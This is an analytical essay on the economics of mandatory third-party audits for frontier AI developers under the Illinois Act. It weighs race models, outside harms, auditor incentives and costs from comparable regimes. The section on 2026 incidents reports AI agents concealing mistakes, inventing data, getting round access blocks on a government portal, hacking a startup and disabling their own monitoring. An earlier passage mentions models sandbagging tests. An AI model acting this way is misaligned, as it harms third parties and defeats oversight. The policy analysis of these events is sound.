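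The evidence that OpenAI wants to keep small rivals out is weak. A company with that aim would want the requirement to cover small rivals, but OpenAI told legislators that focusing on the most capable models would let smaller companies thrive. Other large companies also seem to see little advantage in the Act. The trade group Chamber of Progress, which lists Google, Apple and Amazon as partners, opposed it, and WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* quotes the group's chief executive calling it "all liability and no standards". A trade group does not necessarily speak for every partner, but its opposition is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Act benefits large companies.

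OpenAI may also gain by getting a mild law instead of a strict one. Lehane warns against "policy creep" and says states should not carry out highly technical reviews. OpenAI's proposed federal law would adopt the main state laws and then prevent states from going further, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, told Schweikert that modest standards might get "locked in as the long-term norm". If that happened, large developers would benefit from too little regulation.

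A developer can also have a more respectable reason to support a rule that binds its rivals. In the dilemma zone of the race model, every developer would earn more if all were careful, but each would lose out by being careful alone. Anthropic's statement to WIRED that the law would create a baseline for "every leading AI developer" fits this motive, but it would fit equally well if a company already met the baseline and wanted its rivals to bear the same cost.

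OpenAI's support is good evidence that a company of its size can afford the Illinois audit. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to match the three states' laws, according to Crowell & Moring, so it may have had little left to change. Its support is much weaker evidence of what an audit would cost a company just above the revenue threshold, and it is no evidence of whether the audit prevents enough harm to justify its cost to society.

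### Auditors' interests and the effect of licensing

Auditors have a more obvious interest in mandates. Each new requirement brings them customers who cannot refuse, while developers and their users share the cost. The Malackowskis, who call for an AI assurance profession with accreditation and peer review, co-founded AIQA Global, which sells AI assurance. Fathom would naturally like its model of independent verification organisations to be adopted. Law firms also get work from new rules. Crowell & Moring advises developers to start looking for qualified evaluators now and invites them to contact its lawyers.

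Having an interest does not make an argument wrong, and the column discloses its authors' positions. The companies on the other side have far more money at stake. According to the NYU center, the New York legislature originally included a similar audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but it was removed after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. So far, auditors have not had more influence than the technology industry. The danger may grow once a mandate creates a large auditing business with the money and a reason to lobby for wider audits.

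Licensing could add to the problem by limiting competition among auditors. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), using doctors as his example, that a profession that controls who may enter it can limit its numbers and so raise its fees. AI auditors would be in a strong position to charge high fees, because every large developer in Illinois will need one from the same date and few firms may qualify. The fine limits those fees somewhat, because a developer could pay it instead.

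Licensing also costs public money. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for the federal centre that would, among other tasks, run its licensing scheme, according to the legal research group LawAI. Dunne (2026) notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that the draft's compulsory outside assessment is more onerous than the European Union's approach, which lets manufacturers declare their own products compliant. The comparison is loose, because the EU treats general-purpose AI separately.

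But the Illinois critics mostly complained that the state had too little licensing. Unless they oppose any mandate, they can hardly object that anyone may be an auditor and also that a licence would keep people out. A licence also need not be very restrictive. California's registry, for example, doesn't cap the number of auditors. How much a licence raises fees will depend on its conditions and on whether established auditors help to write them.

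### Different rules in different states

If five states each required their own $3 million audit, a developer would pay $15 million a year for much the same information. Kudon complained that Illinois had already broken an understanding that the first three states would follow one framework. Lehane supports audits but warns that a patchwork of state laws would divert resources that developers could better invest in safety, especially at start-ups and small companies.

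Illinois is the only state that requires such an audit, as DLA Piper points out, so for now no developer has to pay for one in two states. The three state laws share nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, and Crowell & Moring tells developers that a single compliance programme can serve all three. Writing about an earlier patchwork of state laws, the International Center for Law & Economics acknowledged that differences between states cost small firms more per unit of revenue, but thought the problem "may be overstated" because states tend to copy one another.

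More mandates are possible, however. In 2025, a Michigan legislator introduced a bill that included third-party audits (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). If other states follow, the extra cost will depend mainly on whether they accept each other's audits. Two states with the same definitions could still disagree about who counts as independent or what a report must contain.

Adding requirements can also shut out companies that meet all of them. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) analyses licences whose value to a company depends on how its AI performs in tests. The regulator wants the licence to be worth buying only for companies that comply. Suppose it requires more than 70% correct answers on each of two tasks. One model gets 90% on the first and 60% on the second, and another gets the reverse, so both fail. A company that uses each model for half of the questions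 gets 75% on both tasks and passes. But its expected return from any licence is the average of what it would earn using each model alone, so a licence that is unprofitable with either model alone is also unprofitable for the company that passes.

This problem would not arise with only one of the two tasks. Singh and colleagues conclude that a checklist can fail even if each item on it would work alone. Their result concerns licences tied to test scores, so it does not apply to the Illinois audit, but it could matter if several states set their own performance standards.

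Some critics object even to a common standard if a few states set it. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, accuse legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of trying to impose their will on the country. Dunne expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as many companies did with Europe's privacy law. That would reduce duplication but also give Illinois the national influence that Frazier and Thierer fear. A federal law could settle who sets the standard, though perhaps not for long. The draft Great American AI Act would restrict state laws on AI model development for only three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

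## The case that too little auditing is the greater danger

The race model includes only what AI developers gain and lose. If it also included harm to everyone else, society would prefer safety at a much wider range of risk levels, and if the possible catastrophe were large enough, overregulation would hardly matter. Supporters of audits add that outsiders cannot judge the danger from what developers say about themselves, and that some harms are permanent while most delays are not. But nobody knows how likely the worst harms are, and the incidents of 2026 provide only partial evidence.

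### Harm to people outside the race

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so a disaster that does $100 trillion of damage costs the owners of a $500 billion company no more than one that does $500 billion. Bova and colleagues think AI companies are unlikely to fully account for the harm to citizens from misinformation or a failure of critical infrastructure.

Some simple arithmetic, which is not in their paper, shows how much this matters. Suppose a disaster costs outsiders e times the prize that the developers lose. Two careful developers earn 1 between them, measured in units of B/W, the prize per round at the safe pace. Two hasty ones work s times as fast, win the prize with probability 1 − p_r, and otherwise do e times as much damage to others. Society prefers safety when

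1 > s × [(1 − p_r) − e × p_r],

which is the same as

**p_r > (1 − 1/s) / (1 + e).**

| Harm to outsiders, as a multiple of the prize (e) | Society prefers safety above (s = 1.5) | Society prefers safety above (s = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 17% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 3% | 7% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Developers ignore harm to outsiders when they choose whether to work safely, so their threshold does not change. At a speed advantage of 4, they still work safely only when the risk is above 92%. If a disaster does outsiders harm worth ten times the prize, the dilemma zone runs from 7% to 92%, and a safety rule causes overregulation only when the risk is below 7%.

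The right value of e depends on the kind of disaster. Suppose the prize is worth $1 trillion. An accident that does $1 billion of property damage, about the least that counts as a catastrophe under the Illinois Act, gives an e of 0.001 and leaves the threshold almost unchanged. A pandemic that kills ten million people, with each life valued at $10 million, gives an e of 100. The argument for audits is therefore much stronger for engineered pandemics than for ordinary accidents.

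A fair comparison should also count what outsiders gain. If users benefit nine times as much as developers do, the technology's total benefit is ten times the prize. A harm of ten times the prize then only equals that benefit, and at a speed advantage of 4 the threshold goes back up from 7% to 37.5%.

In a 2023 preprint, Bova and colleagues included harm to others in their model of auditors. When this harm equalled 20% of the benefit of having new AI capabilities as soon as possible, auditing improved welfare significantly more than it did without the harm. This was because preventing each disaster was worth more, not because the audits changed behaviour more. If the harm is larger still, they conclude, overregulation "ceases to be an important concern", and a government can justify larger payments to auditors, higher detection rates and fines for negligent auditors. They also warn that companies'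 voluntary safety agreements cannot replace government targets, because such agreements leave out harm to others.

Large externalities also weaken their argument for private auditors over a state regulator, which counted it as an advantage that private auditors give up where they cannot deter developers. Suppose that s is 4, the risk is 50% and a disaster does outsiders harm worth twice the prize. Developers will then hurry whatever their auditor does. Thorough auditing cuts each developer's gains from 1.0 to 0.7, but it also cuts the average harm to outsiders, per developer, from 2.0 to 1.28. The total improves from −1.0 to −0.58, so it is better for auditors to stay even though they deter nobody, but at a modest payment they would leave.

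### Disasters that hurt every developer

One company's failure can also hurt its rivals. In 2008, a Chinese producer sold baby formula contaminated with melamine, which put thousands of babies in hospital and made people distrust Chinese milk for at least a decade. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues use this case and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident to argue that one failure can set back a whole industry. Bova and colleagues imagine a similar case in AI, where a disaster provokes a government backlash and investment dries up.

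They find that shared disasters enlarge the dilemma zone. A rough calculation with the original payoffs shows why. If either of two hasty developers can destroy the prize for both, and their disasters are independent, the prize survives with probability (1 − p_r)². Society then prefers safety when p_r is above 1 − 1/√s, where s is the speed advantage. When s is 4, society's threshold falls from 75% to 50%. A hasty rival now endangers developers too, but this lowers their threshold only from 92% to 88%, so the dilemma zone more than doubles in width.

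Han and colleagues missed this effect because their test of shared disasters covered only harm to a safe rival. The danger arises when both developers are hasty, because each then faces the other's risk as well as its own.

Bova and colleagues add that auditors can more easily deter unsafe work when disasters are shared, though the effect is small in this calculation. If auditors catch 60% of unsafe developers, developers choose safety once the risk exceeds 76%, compared with 78% when disasters are not shared. Much of the larger dilemma zone would therefore still need better auditors or harsher penalties.

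### What outsiders cannot check

Brundage and colleagues argue that developers of the most capable models cannot simply publish everything and let others judge, because many details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They expect published information to become less useful for several reasons. A company may use its most dangerous models only internally, and it may withhold details of its safeguards that could help criminals get round them. Systems are also becoming more complicated, and a model might deliberately perform badly on a test. An auditor with confidential access can examine all this and publish a conclusion without revealing the secrets.

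They also doubt that companies can judge themselves well. A safety team may feel pressure to narrow its tests or approve a product early when its employer wants to release on time, and close colleagues tend to talk one another out of their doubts. An outside auditor has less reason to give in to the deadline or to colleagues' reassurances.

The same paper explains why voluntary audits may not be enough. A careful developer pays for its precautions, while a careless one can make the same safety claims for less. If customers cannot tell them apart, the careful developer is at a disadvantage. Audits let customers see the difference, but if only some developers buy them, the careful ones bear the cost and the public is still exposed to the other developers' systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore want wide participation, though their immediate recommendations rely on insurance and government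 purchasing instead of a general mandate. They note that in product testing, legal mandates "have often been necessary to ensure full participation".

Many of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems, so they have a stake in the answer. But the paper concedes that audits have real costs, which rise with the level of confidence an auditor has to provide, and that a single demanding standard would be too burdensome where a lighter check would be enough.

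New York's RAISE Act shows how little a disclosure rule can require. Schwab points out in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that a developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but hiring a box-ticking consultant satisfies the law as well as hiring a rigorous laboratory. Like the Illinois Act, the law also rewards developers for promising little. Schwab wants mandatory assessors to check compliance, which is all the Illinois audit covers, and also to repeat the developer's tests of its models' capabilities, try to break its safeguards, and judge whether its framework is adequate.

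Schwab would first pass the requirement to judge frameworks and then write the criteria, whereas CCIA asked Illinois to do the reverse. Until the criteria are written, developers might pay for judgements that nobody can defend.

She supports her case with past failures. Boeing's own employees certified much of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also earning consulting fees from it. These cases are good evidence against letting companies certify themselves or hire auditors with conflicts of interest, but weaker evidence for audits in general, because Enron had an outside auditor. A list of disasters also leaves out any audits that cost a great deal and prevented nothing.

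### Harms that cannot be undone

A government can repeal an audit rule it finds too strict, but some of the harms that audits might prevent are irreversible. People could die, and once thieves have copied a model's weights, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. In a 1974 paper on environmental preservation, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that people who expect to learn more have a reason to wait before taking an irreversible step.

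Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being unsafe. It is worth 10 to society if it is safe and does permanent damage of 30 if it is not. Releasing it at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. A perfect check that costs 1 in fees and delay raises this to 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. A check that costs the same but finds only 60% of unsafe models still raises it to 4.6. But if the developer could withdraw an unsafe model after it had done damage of only 3, releasing at once would be worth 7.4, more than the 7 from a perfect check.

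Many industries became safer by learning from accidents that society could survive. The United States began requiring approval of drugs before sale only after the medicine elixir sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, and it raised aviation standards sharply after a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Brundage and colleagues hope the AI industry can improve without a catastrophe forcing it to. Waiting for accidents is reasonable when each one does limited harm, but not when the first could be as bad as a pandemic.

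This argument has limits. Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance if patients die before an AI system helps to find a treatment. The argument also supports checks that come before the irreversible step, whereas the Illinois audit is yearly and need not precede a release. The audit could still help if it made a company's routine precautions more reliable before it released its next model.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

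On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of models that had concealed mistakes, invented data or acted without permission during training or evaluation. It also said it did not believe the industry could continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. A month later, OpenAI had published 19 cases in total (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). It rated two of the latest cases critical, but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened.

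Some agents affected outsiders. In June, an agent researching public spending on medicine reportedly got round repeated blocks on an Australian Medicare statistics portal, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*. The government did not hear of the breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said its direct effects were minor but called it "completely unacceptable", the magazine Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). He also criticised OpenAI's response, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

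In July, another OpenAI agent got onto the open web during a test and by itself hacked Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models, according to Science Media Centre's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself*. OpenAI disclosed this attack the next day. But an outside report revealed a further incident, and OpenAI then acknowledged that misalignment, meaning AI behaviour its developers did not intend, had begun to cause "new types of real-world impact" (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

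These events support the claim that outsiders depend on what a developer notices and chooses to reveal. They are much weaker evidence about p_r, the chance that a developer who skips safety work will lose everything. OpenAI lost nothing on that scale. The 19 cases do not give a rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many agent runs produced them. A developer that looks harder for problems and publishes more of them will also seem more dangerous than one that does neither.

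The severity of incidents may be more informative than their number. By June, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had collected in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions. The agent both exceeded its task and acted deceptively in 25 of them, but it did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence in any of them. In October, however, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

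Experts who see the same evidence can still disagree. After one incident, OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, read its agents' unredacted records for six days. One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to the website Globaia. She was describing how close the behaviour seemed to a takeover, not the probability of one. In its October review of Anthropic's risk report, by contrast, METR judged the catastrophic risk from misalignment in that company's models to be low as of July, mainly because the models had limited abilities.

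The best-known numerical estimates are older. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually accurate forecasting record, gave 0.38%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than a third gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. These forecasts cover the whole world over many years and allow for whatever precautions people will take, so they are not estimates of p_r, which concerns a single developer that takes no precautions.

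The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. ChatGPT came out four years ago. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe has been constant since then, four years without one rules out only a yearly chance above about 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Four years is too short to tell a yearly risk of 10% from one of 0.01%.

### Whether faster development is riskier

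The basic race model treats speed and risk as unrelated, so a larger speed advantage always strengthens the case for haste. If speed itself creates danger, a larger advantage can weaken that case. Suppose each additional unit of speed adds 30 percentage points of risk. At a speed advantage of 1.5, the risk is 15%, below the 33% threshold above which society prefers safety. At an advantage of 4, the risk is 90% and the threshold is 75%, so society prefers safety. If risk equals r × (s − 1), where s is the speed advantage and r is the risk added per unit of speed, society prefers safety when s is above 1/r, or about 3.3 in this example. If a disaster also costs outsiders as much as the prize, society prefers safety when s is above about 1.7.

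On the opposing view, that safety work is more effective once a technology is close, slowing developers years in advance achieves little.

The two views partly concern different kinds of speed. A technology might be no more dangerous if it arrives in 2030 instead of 2035, but a company that releases a finished model without testing it still takes an avoidable risk. Audits mostly affect whether companies do such tests, so someone can doubt that a general slowdown would help and still support audits. The opposing view does suggest that an audit is more useful shortly before a dangerous ability appears than long before anyone knows what to look for.

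### Whether speculative harms can justify any cost

Critics can reply that this reasoning will justify any rule if the imagined disaster is large enough. A $3 million audit is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a pandemic that does $100 trillion of damage by three in 100 million, which is too small to measure. Adam Thierer warned in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that policies built around hypothetical worst cases prevent the best cases from happening. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that strict precaution forbids every course of action, including regulation, because every course carries some risk.

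An audit could also make a disaster more likely. An auditor's copy of a security plan might leak, or a favourable report might make a company careless. When the possible harm is enormous, a tiny increase in its probability matters as much as a tiny reduction. So besides pointing to the size of the disaster, supporters need a plausible account of how a particular audit would prevent it and good reason to think the audit would not make things worse.

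Sunstein favoured a margin of safety against the worst catastrophes, even when their probability is unknown, while considering its cost. This is a reasonable answer to the critics, because the probability still limits how much an audit can be worth. If the yearly chance of the $100 trillion pandemic were one in a billion, even an audit that removed it completely would save only $100,000 a year on average, far less than its fee. If the chance were 1%, an audit that removed a thousandth of it would save $1 billion a year.

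## What audits cost and how much they delay

The Illinois Act's audit requirement starts in 2028, so its cost has to be estimated from AI testing, financial audits and product certification. These suggest that a yearly audit would cost a large developer millions of dollars, much of it in its own employees' time, but would hardly delay its model releases. Audits can do far more economic damage when a product has to wait for them, especially if auditors are scarce.

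### Fees and staff time

Running standard tests on an AI model is fairly cheap. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2025) ran 21,730 trials of AI agents, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. Safety evaluations cost more because experts have to design the tests, look for ways around a model's safeguards and interpret the results. In 2025, the European Commission's AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The British government gave its AI testing taskforce an initial £100 million in 2023. Both budgets also pay for research and tools, so they don't show how much a single audit costs.

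The Illinois audit involves less testing and more reading of records. The auditor's report must describe its methods, assess the developer's internal controls and list everyone who took part, according to a July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee. If ten people worked on this full-time for three months at $400 an hour, the fee would be about $2 million. This is a rough estimate, because the staffing and hourly rate are guesses.

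Deeper audits would cost more. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first is the best that auditors achieve today, and the second requires auditors to see more confidential information and examine the whole company. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible, so any price for those would be a guess. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want auditors to return after major changes. A developer would then pay for more than one visit a year, although automated checks could make later visits cheaper.

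The best evidence on what audits cost inside a company comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess their company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. Larger companies must also hire an outside auditor to attest that the controls work. This attestation resembles the Illinois audit, which also examines a company's controls and its compliance with stated rules.

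In 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, expected the managers' assessment to cost about $91,000 a year per company. Companies that answered a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, a professional association, reported spending an average of $4.36 million in the first year. This included about $1.34 million for their own staff, $1.72 million for outside help such as consultants and software, and $1.30 million for the auditor's fee. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the SEC left out the auditor's fee and the survey covered unusually large companies, but the SEC's estimate still gave companies little idea of how much they would spend.

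The survey also shows that the fee may be less than half of the total cost. If a frontier developer's other costs were in the same proportion to the fee, an audit with a $2 million fee would cost it about $6.7 million in total. The cost might fall with experience. A 2009 SEC survey found that the average yearly cost of complying with Section 404 fell from $2.87 million before regulators simplified the rules in 2007 to $2.33 million afterwards.

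Surveys rely on companies' own accounts of their spending, and companies that dislike a rule may exaggerate. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, Iliev (2010) used a more reliable method, comparing companies just above and just below $75 million in publicly held shares, the threshold at which Section 404 initially applied. These companies should otherwise be much alike, so a difference in their costs probably comes from the rule. Because some companies might have kept themselves small to avoid it, Iliev also used their size in 2002, before the rule took effect, to predict which would have to comply. He found that Section 404 nearly doubled audit fees for companies near the threshold and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies.

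His estimate includes the managers' assessment as well as the auditor's attestation, because companies above the threshold had to start both at once. A 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates public spending and programmes for Congress, came closer to isolating the cost of the attestation. It found that companies' audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost their exemption from the attestation. It also found that larger companies pay more in total, but smaller ones pay more relative to their size.

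The large increase in 2004 is probably a better guide to the cost of the first Illinois audits than the 13% in the recent review. By the time of that review, managers had years of practice in assessing their controls, and auditors' methods were settled. AI auditors will have to develop their methods while they work, and their clients have no AI auditor who already knows the company. The 13% may be closer to what an additional check would cost once AI auditing is an established profession.

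### The dispute over the European estimates

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected an average high-risk system to cost about €170,000. Meeting the Act's requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, and verifying compliance another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these additions equal 5% to 9% of the system's cost. Users would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where it was needed.

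The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, published a much higher estimate the same year. It calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a small or medium-sized company with one high-risk system might have to pay up to €400,000. The €400,000 figure comes largely from a study the Commission had ordered. That study estimated that a quality management system, meaning a company's documented procedures for controlling its own work, would cost up to about €330,000 to set up, plus €71,000 a year to maintain.

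Three researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, which had led the study, replied that the €31 billion estimate was wrong. It applied the cost of high-risk systems to AI spending in general, although they expected only a small share of systems to be high-risk. It also assumed that companies would start with none of the required procedures in place. These are good objections to the total, but they are weaker for a start-up with a single high-risk product and no quality management system, which could face a bill far above the Commission's average.

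Neither side's figures are very useful for estimating what audits would cost frontier developers. A frontier model can cost thousands of times as much as the Commission's average system, but the cost of checking it is unlikely to rise in proportion. Most of the disputed cost is also for the developer's own procedures, so a company that already has good ones would pay for little beyond the check itself.

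### What governments expect to spend

Official cost estimates for the American state proposals mostly cover the government's own spending. California's Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year enrolling auditors and handling complaints about them, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Legislators later revised the bill, so the registry it now requires may cost more or less.

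The version the committee examined allowed the agency to charge auditors for its reasonable administrative costs. If 20 auditors enrolled and covered all of those costs, each would owe $250,000 to $500,000 a year. Large accounting firms could pay that and pass it on to clients, but a small research group might decide not to enrol. The California Board of Accountancy warned that the state might also have to pay to coordinate regulators with overlapping responsibilities.

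Virginia expected to need less. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) estimated that a programme to license independent verification organisations would cost $1 million to set up, plus $860,000 in the first year, rising to about $1.4 million in the fifth. The estimate included two employees and a 12-member advisory board. The yearly cost rose only because the number of AI projects was expected to grow by 20% a year from an initial 20, at about $25,000 per project. That $25,000 was mainly for keeping the state's own register of AI projects up to date, so it is not the price of an audit. Legislators chose a feasibility study instead, and the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) provides $25,000 in total for it.

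A January 2026 Senate floor analysis of California's SB 813 called the state's costs "unknown, potentially significant". Its one firm number, about $10,500 for a day in court, was for lawsuits involving a liability presumption that legislators later dropped. The law as GovBuddy reproduces it should save some money, because it requires the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that companies have already bought to meet similar requirements.

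Broader audit rules can be expensive for governments that use AI. AB 1018, a California bill, would require independent audits of systems that make important decisions about people. It could cost state and local agencies millions of dollars, according to StateScoop's *California’s high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report*. The state's water board was one of the agencies that expected such costs.

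These sums are small compared with the damage frontier audits are supposed to prevent, and even with the budgets of large developers. A legislature that considered only these sums would miss most of a mandate's cost, because developers pay for the audits.

### Whether audit costs keep companies out

A $6.7 million audit bill would equal 1.3% of revenue for a developer at the Illinois threshold. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, a company with revenue of just over $50 million might also need an auditor, and the same bill would equal 13% of its revenue. But revenue is often a poor guide to what frontier developers can afford. The Act would cover such a company only if it had spent at least $1 billion on developing AI, and the audit would add less than 0.7% to that spending.

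Companies sometimes change their behaviour to avoid an audit, as some did under Sarbanes-Oxley. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that companies below the $75 million line invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders, which would help them stay below it. A fast-growing AI developer has less reason to do this, because it would have to turn away customers to keep its revenue under $500 million, and the lost growth would cost far more than an audit.

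In 2012, the JOBS Act excused newly listed companies with less than $1 billion in revenue from the auditor's attestation for up to five years. Dambra, Field and Gustafson (2015), in *The JOBS Act and IPO Volume*, estimated that the law led 21 more companies a year to go public, a 25% increase. But the law also let companies keep their plans confidential for longer, and the increase was largest among companies with valuable secrets, such as biotechnology firms. The audit exemption may therefore explain only a small part of the increase.

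A later paper, *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024), estimated that disclosure and governance rules, including many besides Section 404, cost the median listed American company 4.1% of its market value. But it found that rising regulatory costs explained only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies.

A company that finds these rules too expensive can usually stay private and keep operating. A developer that cannot afford an AI audit has fewer choices, so the same cost could do more harm. But training a frontier model costs so much that few companies that need an Illinois audit will be unable to afford one.

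### When a product has to wait

The European Union's stricter rules for medical devices took effect in May 2021, when too few organisations could issue the certificates they required. All but the simplest devices needed new certificates from notified bodies, which are private organisations that governments authorise to assess products. Only about 20 had qualified under the new rules by then, for a market with many thousands of devices.

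By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. Certification typically took 13 to 18 months. In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, a trade association, more than half of responding manufacturers planned to withdraw some devices. In 2023, the EU postponed the deadlines for older devices to 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk.

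The survey may overstate the damage, because a trade association has an interest in showing that a rule does harm and because some planned withdrawals may never happen. Some of the devices may also have been obsolete, or too poorly tested to deserve a certificate. But the EU moved its deadlines by years, which it would probably not have done if the shortage weren't real.

Frontier AI has few qualified auditors, but it also has few companies to audit, so a handful of good auditors might be enough. In Illinois, a shortage would lead to higher fees, rushed audits or developers breaking the law, but it would not keep a model off the market.

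A shortage of auditors would do more damage if the law made developers wait for an audit before release. Vietnam already requires checks before high-risk systems go into use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a similar rule for frontier models in a June 2026 essay, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. He called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, with releases blocked if a model does not meet high safety standards. If such a rule took effect before there were enough testers, a developer could wait several months for a two-week test. Legislators can avoid this by building up the supply of auditors first, or by letting a release go ahead if the auditor misses a deadline, though the second option would weaken the check when auditors were busiest.

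### Delay in the race model

The race model measures delay by the speed advantage s, how many times faster a developer works if it skips safety measures. If a project takes U weeks without safety work and D weeks longer with it, then

**s = (U + D)/U, and 1 − 1/s = D/(U + D).**

In a short race, society prefers safety when the disaster risk exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is the share of the safe timetable that safety work takes up. A government can therefore calculate the threshold from the project's timetable. The table does this for a project that would take 52 weeks without safety work.

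| Safety work adds | Speed advantage s | Society prefers safety above | Two developers choose safety above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.04 | 4% | 68% |
| 6 weeks | 1.12 | 10% | 70% |
| 26 weeks | 1.5 | 33% | 78% |
| 65 weeks | 2.25 | 56% | 85% |
| 156 weeks | 4 | 75% | 92% |

The fourth row shows a 15-month wait, in the middle of the range for European medical devices. The last row shows the speed advantage that Bova and colleagues assumed for large language models. That advantage would require three years of safety work for every year of other work.

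Actual safety work on such models has taken much less time. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training it. If s were 4, six months would be three quarters of the timetable, leaving only two months for everything else, including the training. If everything else took 18 months, s would be 1.33 and the threshold 25%. Even these figures may be too high, because some of the work in those six months probably also made GPT-4 a better product. A value of 4 fits only the far stricter rule that Bova and colleagues imagined.

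An audit is also only a small part of safety work. The thresholds in the table compare a developer that takes every precaution, and runs no risk, with one that takes none. An audit lowers the risk by some amount and leaves the rest. If it reduces the disaster risk from p₀ to p₁, and s now measures only the time that the audit adds, then society prefers the audit when

**p₀ − p₁ > (1 − p₁)(1 − 1/s).**

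If the remaining risk is small, an audit is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least about one percentage point for every 1% of the timetable it uses. Suppose an audit of a 52-week project reduces the risk from 10% to 5%. The developers' average gains rise by about 1.6% if the audit adds two weeks, but fall by about 5% if it adds six. The audit stops being worthwhile at a delay of just under three weeks.

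An audit may also find problems that take months to fix. An assessment of the audit should count both the months of delay and the disasters that the repairs prevent.

A yearly audit that runs alongside development, as in Illinois, adds almost nothing to D. It could still slow a project by taking up engineers' time. If it used 1% of that time and slowed the project in proportion, s would be 1.01, and the audit would have to lower the risk by about one percentage point. But lawyers and compliance staff would do much of the work, so the delay should be smaller.

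Even these thresholds may overstate how much society loses from a short delay, because the model counts gains per round. If people value a one-time invention 5% less for each year they wait, a six-week delay reduces its value by about 0.6% instead of 10%.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic chose to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. No law or auditor required the delay, so it shows how long one company was willing to wait for additional safety work but doesn't directly measure the cost of an audit.

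If the project would otherwise have taken a year, the six-week delay makes s 1.12 and society's threshold about 10%. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Besides accepting the delay, Anthropic is moving many researchers from improving its models' abilities to alignment and safety, as a reader points out in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

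The delay may hardly matter for overall AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop its research. For a delay of two and a half days in a year, s would be 1.007 and the threshold 0.7%, less than a tenth of the threshold for six weeks.

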